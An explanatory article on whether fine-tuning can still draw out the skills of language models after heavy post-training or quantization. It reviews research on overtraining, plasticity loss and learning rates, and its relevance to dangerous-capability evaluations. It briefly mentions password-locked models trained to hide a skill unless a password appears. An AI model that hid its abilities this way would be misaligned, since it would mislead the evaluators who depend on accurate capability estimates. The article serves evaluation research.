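# Can later fine-tuning recover a model's capabilities after heavy post-training and quantization?

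## The claim, and what training and quantization do to a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of stored numbers called weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a modest set of examples from one task. Companies do it to adapt a model to their own work. Evaluators, who establish what a model can do, use it because a little training can bring out a skill that the model has but does not show when asked. Researchers use the term elicitation for attempts to get the best performance a model is capable of, whether by prompting or by training.

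Some researchers and practitioners suspect that fine-tuning is a poor test of whether a model has a skill if the model has been heavily post-trained or quantized. Post-training is all the training that follows the initial stage of learning to predict text. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a coarse grid of values. If either treatment leaves a model that further training can hardly improve, failing to fine-tune a skill back is weak evidence that the skill is missing.

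The question matters in practice because developers now use fine-tuning in safety assessments. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed how OpenAI had fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to estimate what a hostile user could get out of them in biology and hacking. METR recommended reporting refusal rates before and after the fine-tuning, and stating which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability. It also recommended training data closer to one of the biology tests, and OpenAI added a set of laboratory protocols in which it had used its o3 model to insert errors. Both recommendations address the problem that a low score can have several causes. OpenAI also post-trained the gpt-oss models with most of their weights stored at 4.25 bits each, so they combine the two conditions that might make capabilities hard to recover.

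### The argument in premises

No single paper appears to set out the argument in full. Pieced together from scattered remarks, it runs as follows:

1. Evaluators fine-tune a model on a task to find out whether it could do the task. If the score stays low, they conclude that the model lacks the ability.
2. This conclusion is sound only if the same training would have raised the score of a model that did have the ability.
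3. Heavy post-training or coarse quantization may leave a model that responds weakly to training, or one that loses other skills when someone trains it.
4. On such a model, a low score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing.

If training barely changes a model, failing to bring out a skill is only weak evidence that the skill is absent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden skill, and that a short training run never succeeds when the skill is absent. If training brings out a hidden skill 95% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the skill is there to about 5% (0.05 divided by 1.05). If training barely changes the model and brings out a hidden skill only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to only about 38% (0.60 divided by 1.60).

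It is an open question whether heavy post-training and quantization make models harder to train, and by how much. A fine-tuning test would still work on a model that needs twice the usual number of examples, provided the test used enough of them, but it would fail on a model that no feasible amount of training can change.

The argument gives no reason to believe that a skill is present. If a model responds poorly to training, a failed fine-tune should barely change an evaluator's opinion about whether it has the skill. The argument is also useless without an independent measurement of how well the model trains, because it could otherwise explain away any failure. A successful fine-tune is ambiguous too, because enough training can teach a model a skill it didn't already have.

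### The GPT-4 fine-tuning exchange

An early public trace of the suspicion dates from 6 November 2023, when OpenAI opened an experimental program for fine-tuning GPT-4. The company wrote in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) that preliminary results indicated this "requires more work to achieve meaningful improvements" than fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5, where the gains had been substantial. OpenAI gave no reason. It measured the improvements against what it called the base model, apparently meaning the GPT-4 that customers were already using, which had been through post-training. Researchers use the term more strictly, for a model that has had no post-training.

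OpenAI later softened the wording. Its page *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* warns that GPT-4 fine-tuning "may require more work" and steers developers toward GPT-4o, a faster and cheaper model that became generally available for fine-tuning on 20 August 2024.

An outside test by the company Supersimple pointed the same way. It fine-tuned three generations of OpenAI models and compared them on 100 questions of its own. The Decoder reported that the old Davinci model improved markedly, GPT-3.5 less, and GPT-4 least. Supersimple read this as a trend of diminishing returns, but 100 questions from one firm can't separate that explanation from another. A stronger model starts from a higher score and has less room to improve, so the same pattern would appear even if all three models were equally easy to train.

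OpenAI's remark also came up on an internet forum where people were discussing the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had made available to only a few researchers. One participant had seen fine-tuning greatly improve GPT-3.5 in narrow fields and had expected the same of GPT-4. The participant also believed that training on human ratings had drastically narrowed the range of text the public model could produce, and that the base model might be far more powerful when used skillfully. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on AI, doubted that the difficulty was new. Gwern recalled that the first fine-tuning service for GPT-3 had also disappointed its users and that OpenAI had withdrawn it for a long time. Gwern guessed that OpenAI had been selling some cheap, partial form of training.

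After OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, Gwern wrote in the same thread that the company had apparently confirmed the guess. Gwern concluded that a failed fine-tune through such a service gives at best "a loose lower bound" on what a model can do, meaning that the model can do at least as well as its fine-tuned score and possibly far better.

This supports the conclusion of the argument above, but for a different reason. Gwern criticized the training method, whereas the suspicion about trainability concerns the state of the model. Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove the doubt about the method by training all of them. Gwern recommended this and said it had become possible with Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training every weight would not help if the weights themselves had become hard to train. The models in this exchange are now several generations old,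 and the exchange is of interest mainly because it made a vague worry specific.

### What training does to the weights

Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the correct continuation a low probability. For each weight the program also computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is one gradient step:

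new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.70, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, one training step changes the weight to 0.698. The learning rate scales the size of each step. Training changes little in the time available if the rate is too small, but steps that are too large overshoot and wreck what the model had already learned. A full training run takes a great many steps.

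This first stage, pretraining, produces the base model, which does little besides continue text. According to VentureBeat, a base model has no built-in guardrails, stylistic preferences or refusals. Some researchers value it for its more varied output.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers supplied by developers, through the same kind of gradient step as before. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from checking whether a sum is correct or from a second model trained on human preferences.

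According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, preference training reduces the variety of a model's answers so severely that raising the temperature, a setting that adds randomness, no longer produces many different completions. This would hamper further reinforcement learning in particular. If ten attempts at a problem are all the same, they all get the same score, so there is no better attempt to reinforce.

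Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common economy. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. The project page for Cornell University's *ModuLoRA*, a method for fine-tuning 2-bit models, gives the formula for one layer of the network:

W = W₀ + ABᵀ

Here W₀ is the frozen table of weights, while A and B are two narrow tables that training can change. A starts as random noise and B as zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. A square layer with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. If A and B have 16 columns each, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of that total. However, the correction can take only a restricted form, of rank 16 in this example, however long training lasts. That may be enough to adjust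 how a model answers but too little for a deep change, which was essentially Gwern's complaint.

A fine-tune can also fail for ordinary reasons, which an evaluator has to rule out before blaming the model. The learning rate may be wrong. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends raising it if the model does not seem to converge. The examples may also be too uniform. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, also on Gwern's website, suggests that fine-tuning may underperform because the learning is superficial, and cites findings that adding paraphrases or question-and-answer pairs improves results even though they contain no new information. Prompt layout matters too. GPT-3.5 can play chess much better or much worse after fine-tuning, depending on how the training examples present the game.

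### What quantization does to the weights

Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit model needs a grid of at most 16 permitted numbers and a rule for moving every weight onto it. The simplest rule is rounding to the nearest:

rounded weight = step × (weight ÷ step, rounded to a whole number)

For example, rounding to a grid of 16 values, from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, turns weights of 0.70, −0.21 and 0.06 into 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1. The first is unchanged, the second moves by 0.01, and the third moves by 0.04, which is two-thirds of its original size. No weight within the grid's range moves by more than half a step, 0.05, but an error of that size is a much larger fraction of a small weight than of a large one.

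Quesma, a software company, describes the available versions of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The oldest formats round each weight to the nearest value. Common newer ones divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that a block of small weights is rounded in finer steps. Some also use extra bits for the parts of the model that compression damages most. The files range from 54.7 GB at 16 bits per weight to 9.6 GB.

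Post-training quantization (PTQ) means rounding a finished model's weights without retraining it. Despite the name, it is not a kind of post-training, because the model learns nothing. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work well after rounding.

A quantized model might be hard to train further because its weights can only take values on the grid. The gradient step worked out earlier moved a weight from 0.70 to 0.698, which rounds back to 0.7 on a grid with a spacing of 0.1. If the weights are rounded like this after every step, thousands of small steps could leave them unchanged.

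In practice, people leave the quantized weights fixed and train a separate correction. In *QLORA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues froze a model at 4 bits and computed gradients through it, but applied the updates only to a LoRA correction. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU and reported that the method preserved the full task performance of 16-bit fine-tuning. This is evidence against the strong form of the suspicion, that 4-bit storage by itself stops a model from learning. But in *Accurate and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Quantized Large Language Models* (2025), Shen, Lai and colleagues write that existing combinations of quantization and LoRA degrade performance, which is still much less serious than a failure to train. They propose another method to fix this.

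### Three meanings of "damaged"

People who call a model damaged by post-training or quantization may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test. A capability may be lost, so that the weights no longer support it and the model would have to learn it again. The model may have low plasticity, so that further training improves it little, whatever the task. Or it may have high sensitivity, so that a given change to the weights does unusual harm to its existing skills.

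| Condition | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | Retrain the skill, and give the same training to a similar model that never had it | Both learn at the same pace |
| Low plasticity | Train this model and a healthy one on a task that is new to both | This model improves much less |
| High sensitivity | Change the weights of both models by the same amount and retest their existing skills | This model's scores fall further |

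An evaluator is justified in concluding that a model cannot do a task only if the model has lost the capability. If a skill returns slowly during retraining, it may be gone from the weights, or the model may have low plasticity, meaning it is slow to learn everything. An evaluator who runs only the retraining test cannot tell which.

Direct evidence shows that a model's plasticity, or how much it gains from fine-tuning, varies separately from its performance. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during pretraining. Base models trained with higher values gained more from fine-tuning, and some that scored worse after pretraining scored better after fine-tuning. A model's score before fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable guide to its score afterward.

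*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-type models with more than 100 million parameters can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new data, even when trained only on ordinary text. Larger models kept this ability longer, and the paper tentatively concludes that scale delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The affected networks tended to have more barely active units, attention heads that were no longer useful, and larger weights, but none of these alone explained the decline. Both studies make it plausible that long training can leave a model less trainable, but they concern pretraining and don't establish whether post-training or quantization has the same effect.

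In discussions of quantization, "damage" usually refers to a model's sensitivity to rounding. *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*, a forum post about choosing among a model's saved copies, defines absolute damage as the loss after rounding minus the loss before it, and relative damage as that difference divided by the loss before rounding. If rounding raises the loss from 2.50 to 2.75, the absolute damage is 0.25 and the relative damage is 10%. Both figures measure only the immediate effect of rounding. A short training run could fully reverse a large increase in loss, while even a very small increase could be hard to reverse.

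### The recovery fraction

Experiments that impair a skill and then try to restore it are easier to compare on a common scale. The recovery fraction is the share of the lost score that training brings back:

recovery fraction = (score after recovery training − impaired score) ÷ (original score − impaired score)

Suppose a model scores 80 on an arithmetic test, falls to 30 after some treatment, and reaches 70 after recovery training. The fraction of the loss recovered is (70 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.8. A value of 0 means the training restored none of the lost score, and 1 means it restored all of it. The value can exceed 1 if the extra training takes the model past its original score.

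The fraction is unstable when the impairment was small. If the treatment had lowered the score only from 80 to 78, a recovered score of 79 would give 0.5 and one of 80 would give 1, but a one-point difference is noise on most tests. The fraction also measures only one skill. If the same training lowered the model's reading score from 75 to 50, the 0.8 for arithmetic would not reflect that drop.

A high fraction does not by itself establish that the skill was already in the weights before the training. The experimenter also needs to test a similar model that never had the skill. If that model also starts at 30 and the same training takes it only to 45, it has covered 0.3 of the distance to 80. The gap between that and the first model's 0.8 is evidence that something had survived. Password-locked models, which researchers train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, offer a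 more direct check because the experimenter knows beforehand that the skill exists.

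## OLMo-1B: longer pre-training, worse results after fine-tuning

OLMo-1B is a language model with about one billion parameters, made by the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the finished model along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining. Anyone can therefore fine-tune an early and a late version in the same way and compare the results. Springer, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) and found that the latest version ended up worse than an earlier one. This is direct evidence that more training can make a model harder to fine-tune. However, the extra training was pretraining, so applying the finding to heavily post-trained models needs a separate argument.

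### The fine-tuned checkpoints

Springer and colleagues took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which had been trained on 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.353 and 3.094 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The most important comparison is between the last two, whose token counts the paper mostly shortens to 2.3 and 3 trillion.

The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to each checkpoint, using one of several datasets. Anthropic-HH contains 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the models learned to imitate the preferred ones. TULU is a mixture of 490,000 instructions and answers, from which the researchers drew 200,000 at random. They also used LLaVA, a procedure that connects a language model to a vision model and trains it to follow instructions about images.

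AlpacaEval measured how well the models had learned to follow instructions by counting how often a judge, the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, preferred their answers to reference answers. The usual references come from GPT-4 and would have beaten these small models almost every time, so the researchers used answers from another fine-tuned copy of the same model. The scores are therefore comparable only within one model and one dataset. General benchmarks measured what remained of the skills from pretraining. They included ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage).

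For instruction tuning, the researchers tried seven learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, on every checkpoint and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score for each. The worse results therefore can't be explained by a single badly chosen rate that happened to suit the earlier checkpoint.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and over 2% lower on several of the general benchmarks. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, which had half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for pretraining past the point where more of it lowers a model's performance after later modification. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of two or three points, but the term echoes catastrophic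 forgetting, the established name for a neural network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones.

With fine-tuning on images, more pretraining kept improving scores on image tasks but led to larger drops on general benchmarks. On PIQA, the drop was large enough that the longest-pretrained checkpoints finished below earlier ones. The extra pretraining therefore helped one new skill and hurt another, and in both cases fine-tuning did more damage to existing skills.

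Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The models' size may have protected them, or they may not have had enough training for their size. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter for OLMo-1B but only about 430 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Meta's Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, falls between the two at roughly 1,900 per parameter. The researchers leave open whether more pretraining would cause the decline in the 7-billion-parameter models. They also cite an earlier translation study by Isik and others (2024), who measured scores after fine-tuning and did not observe a decline from overtraining.

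The public checkpoints are also flawed evidence because they come from a single training run in which the developers gradually lowered the learning rate. Later checkpoints had therefore both seen more text and trained at lower rates. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

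### Why a better model can break more easily

The researchers first tested a simpler change than fine-tuning. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and measured how much worse it became at predicting web text. They scaled the noise for each layer to the size of that layer's weights at the start of pretraining, so models with short and long pretraining received noise of the same strength.

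The longer a model had trained, the more a given amount of noise hurt it, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the undisturbed model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the noisy version improves too. Later, the gains from pretraining shrink while the sensitivity keeps growing, and the noisy version gets worse. The noisy model's loss therefore follows a U-shaped curve as pretraining increases, and stronger noise moves the bottom of the U to an earlier point.

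A standard approximation describes the competition:

loss after change ≈ base loss + ½ · h · δ²

Here δ is the typical size of the random change to a weight, and h is the curvature of the loss, added up over all the weights. Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. The higher the curvature, the narrower and steeper the valley the model sits in. The formula has no term for the slope of the loss because random changes move the weights up the slope as often as down it, so the slope's effect averages out to zero.

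In this invented example, a developer saves three checkpoints during pretraining. The base loss falls from each checkpoint to the next, but the curvature rises.

| Checkpoint | Base loss | h | Loss after a larger change (δ² = 0.04) | Loss after a smaller change (δ² = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.00 | 2 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| Middle | 2.90 | 5 | 3.00 | 2.925 |
| Late | 2.88 | 8 | 3.04 | 2.92 |

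After the larger change, the middle checkpoint is best and the late one is no better than the early one. After the smaller change, the late checkpoint is still best, by a small margin. It becomes worse than the middle one when δ² exceeds about 0.013, the point at which the extra curvature cancels the 0.02 gain from the extra pretraining. Above about 0.067, even the middle checkpoint is worse than the early one.

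Unlike noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in a chosen direction, so Springer and colleagues tested it separately. They fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including math problems, Python code and movie reviews. They compared models at the same learning rate, as a proxy for changing the weights by the same amount. The measured distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model had pretrained.

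Fine-tuning showed the same pattern as the noise test. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more fine-tuning worsened its prediction of web text. At high enough rates, the web-text loss after fine-tuning first fell and then rose as pretraining got longer. At some of the higher rates, the loss on the new task also turned upward, so the longer-trained model did worse on the task it was fine-tuned on.

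The approximation holds only for small changes. Springer and colleagues compared its predictions with measured losses and found that the true loss was well above the predicted one under strong noise and along most of the path from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Curvature explains why sensitivity rises, but it underestimates how much a large change raises the loss.

### A linear model with a proof

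Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect must occur in a much simpler system, a network that only multiplies its input by two square tables of weights, W₁ and W₂. Pretraining teaches the network to reproduce one fixed table of numbers, which can be broken down into d separate features, each with a strength σ. If the weights start close to zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the network learns the features one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them the longer it is pretrained.

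Now add random noise with variance γ² to both tables of weights. Once the network has learned feature number n, its expected loss after the noise changes by:

σₙ · (2dγ² − σₙ)

Learning the feature removes an error of σₙ², but noise then disturbs that feature too, which adds an error of 2dγ²σₙ. For strong features, the error removed is larger than the error added. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 changes the loss by 1 × (0.5 − 1), a decrease of 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2), an increase of 0.06. Because the strengths only decrease, every later feature also makes the noisy network worse. With enough noise, there is always a point after which more pretraining hurts.

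The theorem about fine-tuning also assumes that the new task consists of the same features with different strengths, that the learning rate is small and the batches are large, and that training runs long enough to nearly converge. Under these conditions, a feature the network never learned in pretraining stays at zero during fine-tuning, while a learned feature moves to the strength the new task requires. The proof shows that if this new strength is more than four times the old one, having learned the feature raises the loss on the original task after fine-tuning.

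For example, suppose a feature has strength 1 in the original task and 5 in the new one. If the network never learned the feature, it contributes an error of 1² = 1 on the original task. If the network did learn it, fine-tuning moves its strength to 5, and the error becomes (5 − 1)² = 16. A network pre-trained for longer has learned more features, so fine-tuning can add more of this error.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can postpone the damage, but the network then fits the new task less well. In the same equations, the network can fit only the features it has already learned, so longer pretraining makes it *better* at the new task. The theorem proves that old skills become more vulnerable with longer pretraining, but it gives no reason to expect that a longer-trained model will fail to learn something new.

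### When tuning the learning rate helps

A smaller learning rate changes the weights less, and in the example with three checkpoints, a smaller change made the late checkpoint the best again. The obvious remedy is therefore to fine-tune longer-trained models with a smaller learning rate, but this works only if they can still learn the new task at that rate.

Springer and colleagues distinguish three possibilities according to how the best learning rate for the new task shifts as pretraining gets longer:

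- If the best rate stays the same, the longer-trained model eventually does worse on both the new task and its old skills.
- If it falls slowly, the new task may go on improving while the old skills deteriorate.
- If it falls quickly, the smaller changes outweigh the greater sensitivity and both improve.

Choosing the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task did not always help in the experiments with the 30-million-parameter model. With very long pretraining, performance on the new task still got worse for two datasets, RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and TREC (sorting questions by type). Prediction of ordinary web text got worse after fine-tuning on math, Python code, movie reviews and RTE. OLMo-1B fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH also got worse at both the new task and predicting web text, despite a separately tuned learning rate for each checkpoint.

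Someone who cares about the old skills can choose a learning rate below the best one for the new task, which delays the decline in those skills but lowers the score on the new task. An evaluator trying to bring out one particular ability would have no reason to accept this trade, since damage to the other skills doesn't matter to them. The troubling results for an evaluator are those where the new task itself got worse at the best available learning rate.

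In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined why fine-tuning at lower learning rates preserves more of a model's general skills. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of rates, and compared the resulting models once they had learned the training examples equally well. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of these skills, so further training doesn't account for all the harm that high rates do.

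To find the source of the extra harm, they measured how far the model's internal representations had rotated away from the base model's. Within a single training step, the rotation grew in proportion to the step size, while the improvement in loss grew less than proportionally. Many small steps can therefore achieve the same improvement as a few large ones with less rotation. Late checkpoints behaved like models fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, with each step rotating the representations more for the same improvement.

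### Is length to blame, or the falling learning rate?

Rofin and colleagues also proposed a cause for the rising sensitivity. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and a lower rate allows training to settle into steeper valleys. The simplest case has one weight, x, and a loss of ½hx². The gradient is hx, so one training step with learning rate η gives:

new x = (1 − ηh) · x

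The weight approaches the bottom of the valley only if the curvature, h, is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a steeper valley, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. The limit on h is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 4,000 at 0.0005. Experiments on other neural networks have found that curvature tends to climb to about this limit and stay there. Nobody has proved that large language models behave the same way, since their training adjusts the step for each weight separately.

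To test the idea, Rofin and colleagues measured sensitivity in saved checkpoints of five language models by adding noise to the weights and recording how much the predictions changed. Sensitivity rose during pretraining in all five. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, were the most informative because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only in a final phase. Sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. SmolLM3 also began to forget much more under fine-tuning at the same point.

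The 3-trillion-token OLMo-1B checkpoint had trained at lower learning rates than the 2.3-trillion-token one, which could account for some or all of the difference between them. The small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch are still evidence that longer training matters, because the learning rate fell to zero in every run and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. That result is compatible with Rofin and colleagues' finding if the time a model spends at low rates matters, since longer runs also spend more steps there. Rofin and colleagues conclude only that falling rates drive the effect "rather than token budget alone". They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is correlational, that most of their models have between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and that they didn't measure how well the fine-tuned models handled new instructions.

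They advise fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still teaches the task and keeping the base model from becoming so sensitive, for instance by shortening or skipping the phase in which the learning rate falls. Quantization also changes all the weights slightly, by rounding them, and its error also grows when the learning rate falls, according to a study they cite by Catalan-Tatjer and others.

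Rofin and colleagues describe an overtrained model as one that learns new things and forgets old things more readily. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that heavily trained models are hard to change. The OLMo-1B results are mainly evidence of high sensitivity. Whether long training also makes models slow to learn is a separate question.

### Do language models become slower learners?

The most direct evidence on that question comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, the paper mentioned earlier that concluded scale only delays the loss. The AI company Zyphra published it in June 2026. Eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers, trained on web text in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, one language at a time, with 5 billion tokens of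 each. Training lasted for up to 48 of these 40-billion-token cycles, each with fresh text.

At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is unrelated to any of the eight languages in the sequence. They tracked the loss on unseen Vietnamese text throughout and computed the area under the loss curve. A small area means the loss fell early, so the copy learned quickly. They then discarded the copy and continued with the original. This procedure is similar to the plasticity test described earlier.

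At first, knowing more of the other languages helped most of the models with Vietnamese. For the 314-million-parameter model the area shrank by more than 1.5%. Eventually, however, it began to grow in every model. The two smallest were already getting slower after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh. These are small changes, and differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often obscured them when the researchers tested more frequently. To estimate when the decline began, they used only the tests that followed Russian, Chinese and German, which had similar effects, and smoothed the results. They fitted this curve:

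T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8, so a larger model can train on fewer tokens per parameter before the decline begins.

The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with one billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. The researchers note that this agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found a decline at the smaller size and none at the larger. The agreement is weak support for the formula because the larger prediction is for a model 22 times the size of any they trained, and two of the eight models lie well off the fitted line. The two groups also measured different things, and a model that learns Vietnamese quickly can still lose its English reasoning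 skills.

The artificial sequence of languages might have caused the slowdown, so the researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight. These models also slowed down, though the largest of the three took longer. It learned Vietnamese more slowly than at its first test after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on the languages in turn.

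The learning rate in these runs rose briefly at the start of each block and then stayed constant. A falling learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues use to explain rising sensitivity, therefore cannot explain the slower learning here. Long training seems to have at least two separate effects, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. The researchers chose each model's rate using short training runs in English, so a different rate might have suited the late tests in Vietnamese better.

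Measurements inside the networks show how loosely the symptoms named earlier followed the slowdown:

- **Inactive units.** The researchers counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of the average for its layer. In the 53-million-parameter model over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, and in the 106-million-parameter model nearly 80% did. But the share stopped growing in the 12-million-parameter model after the fifth cycle, while its learning continued to get worse.
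- **Attention heads.** These are the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Some heads collapsed, concentrating on very few tokens, and others became "lazy", spreading their attention almost evenly over everything. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million-parameter one.
- **Growing weights.** In the 106-million-parameter model the average size of the weights fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles, just as learning was slowing down.

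An evaluator therefore cannot inspect a model for one of these symptoms and infer how well it will respond to fine-tuning.

### From long pretraining to heavy post-training

The results of Springer and colleagues and the Zyphra researchers apply to heavily post-trained models only if post-training raises a model's sensitivity or slows its learning in the same way as pretraining, but with far less text. By the fitted curve, a one-billion-parameter model starts to learn more slowly after 1.8 trillion tokens of training. The 180,000 conversations in Anthropic-HH are tiny by comparison, so the amount of post-training alone is unlikely to have the same effect.

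The case for sensitivity is somewhat stronger. If low learning rates are the main factor, a model could become much more sensitive in a short stretch of training, as SmolLM3 did in the last phase of its pretraining. Developers also use low rates in post-training. But post-training uses different data and, in reinforcement learning, a different training signal, and Springer and colleagues explicitly left reinforcement learning for later work. SFT checkpoints that reinforcement learning fails to improve are closer to the situation in question.

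The suspicion about failed fine-tuning also involves a second disturbance that the OLMo-1B experiment did not. In the experiment, post-training did the damage. An evaluator trying to recover a skill is fine-tuning a model that has already been post-trained. If the base model was sensitive, post-training may have already destroyed the skill. A failed attempt to recover it would then be correct evidence that the skill is gone, even though the model's sensitivity was the reason.

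Extra pretraining lowered OLMo-1B's scores after fine-tuning by two or three points, and the model still learned to follow instructions. A loss of that size could change the verdict on a model close to a threshold, such as a pass mark on a test of dangerous knowledge, but it could not make a model that has a skill look as though it had none. To do that, post-training would have to harm a model's ability to learn much more than any amount of pretraining did in these experiments.

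## Over-tuned checkpoints that reinforcement learning improves little

Developers often post-train a model with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. If too much supervised fine-tuning leaves a model that reinforcement learning can barely improve, post-training alone can keep later training from recovering the model's capabilities, which is what worries evaluators. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately overdid the supervised fine-tuning on one copy of a model, tuned another moderately, and ran the same reinforcement learning on both. The over-tuned copy gained 4.9 points on average, and the moderately tuned copy gained 7.9.

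### Two epochs against thirty-two

For the math experiments, the researchers used EvoLM-4B, a base model with four billion parameters whose pretraining text excluded the test problems. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 math examples and saved one copy after two epochs (passes through the examples) and another after 32. They kept the learning rate constant, and they switched off weight decay to show the full effects of excessive training.

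They then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, sampling eight answers to each problem and checking the final results with a program. Every copy trained on the same problems with the same settings. They tested the copies on five sets of math problems and on three tests outside the training material: GPQA, ARC and MMLU-Pro.

| Starting point for RL | Math, before → after | Other tests, before → after | Average gain |
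|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 → 20.0 | 7.4 → 14.1 | 7.9 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 → 17.5 | 8.3 → 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 32 epochs with a modified loss | 11.7 → 18.3 | 5.4 → 12.1 | 6.7 |
| 32 epochs, then repaired | 8.1 → 19.7 | 2.8 → 15.3 | 12.1 |

The modified loss, DFT, weights each word of the example answers by the probability the model already gives it, which is meant to limit overconfidence. The last row shows the researchers' own repair method, described below.

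The 32-epoch copy scored higher than the two-epoch copy before reinforcement learning but lower afterward. A developer who chose between them by their scores before reinforcement learning would have picked the one that ended up worse. Having less room to improve doesn't explain the 32-epoch copy's smaller gain, because the two-epoch copy reached a higher final score.

The math scores are firmer evidence than the others. ARC and GPQA are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Before reinforcement learning, the two-epoch copy scored 13.4% on ARC and 5.3% on GPQA. Models that score below chance are probably failing to give answers in a form the grading program can read, so their gains may reflect better formatting more than better knowledge. On math, reinforcement learning added 9.2 points to the two-epoch copy and 5.7 to the 32-epoch copy, so over-tuning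 reduced the gain by a little more than a third.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use software tools to handle a simulated customer's requests. They trained it on retail requests. After reinforcement learning, the moderately tuned copy scored 78.3% on retail and the over-tuned copy scored 70.3%. On airline requests, which tested transfer to another business, the over-tuned copy scored higher, 19.9% to 16.1%, although the paper's text describes it as scoring lower on both. Liu and colleagues give no scores from before reinforcement learning, so the gains are unknown.

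Liu and colleagues used one learning rate for all copies, and a different rate might have suited the over-tuned copy better. They also compared the copies after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, so their results can't distinguish a model that learns slowly from one that stops improving at a lower level.

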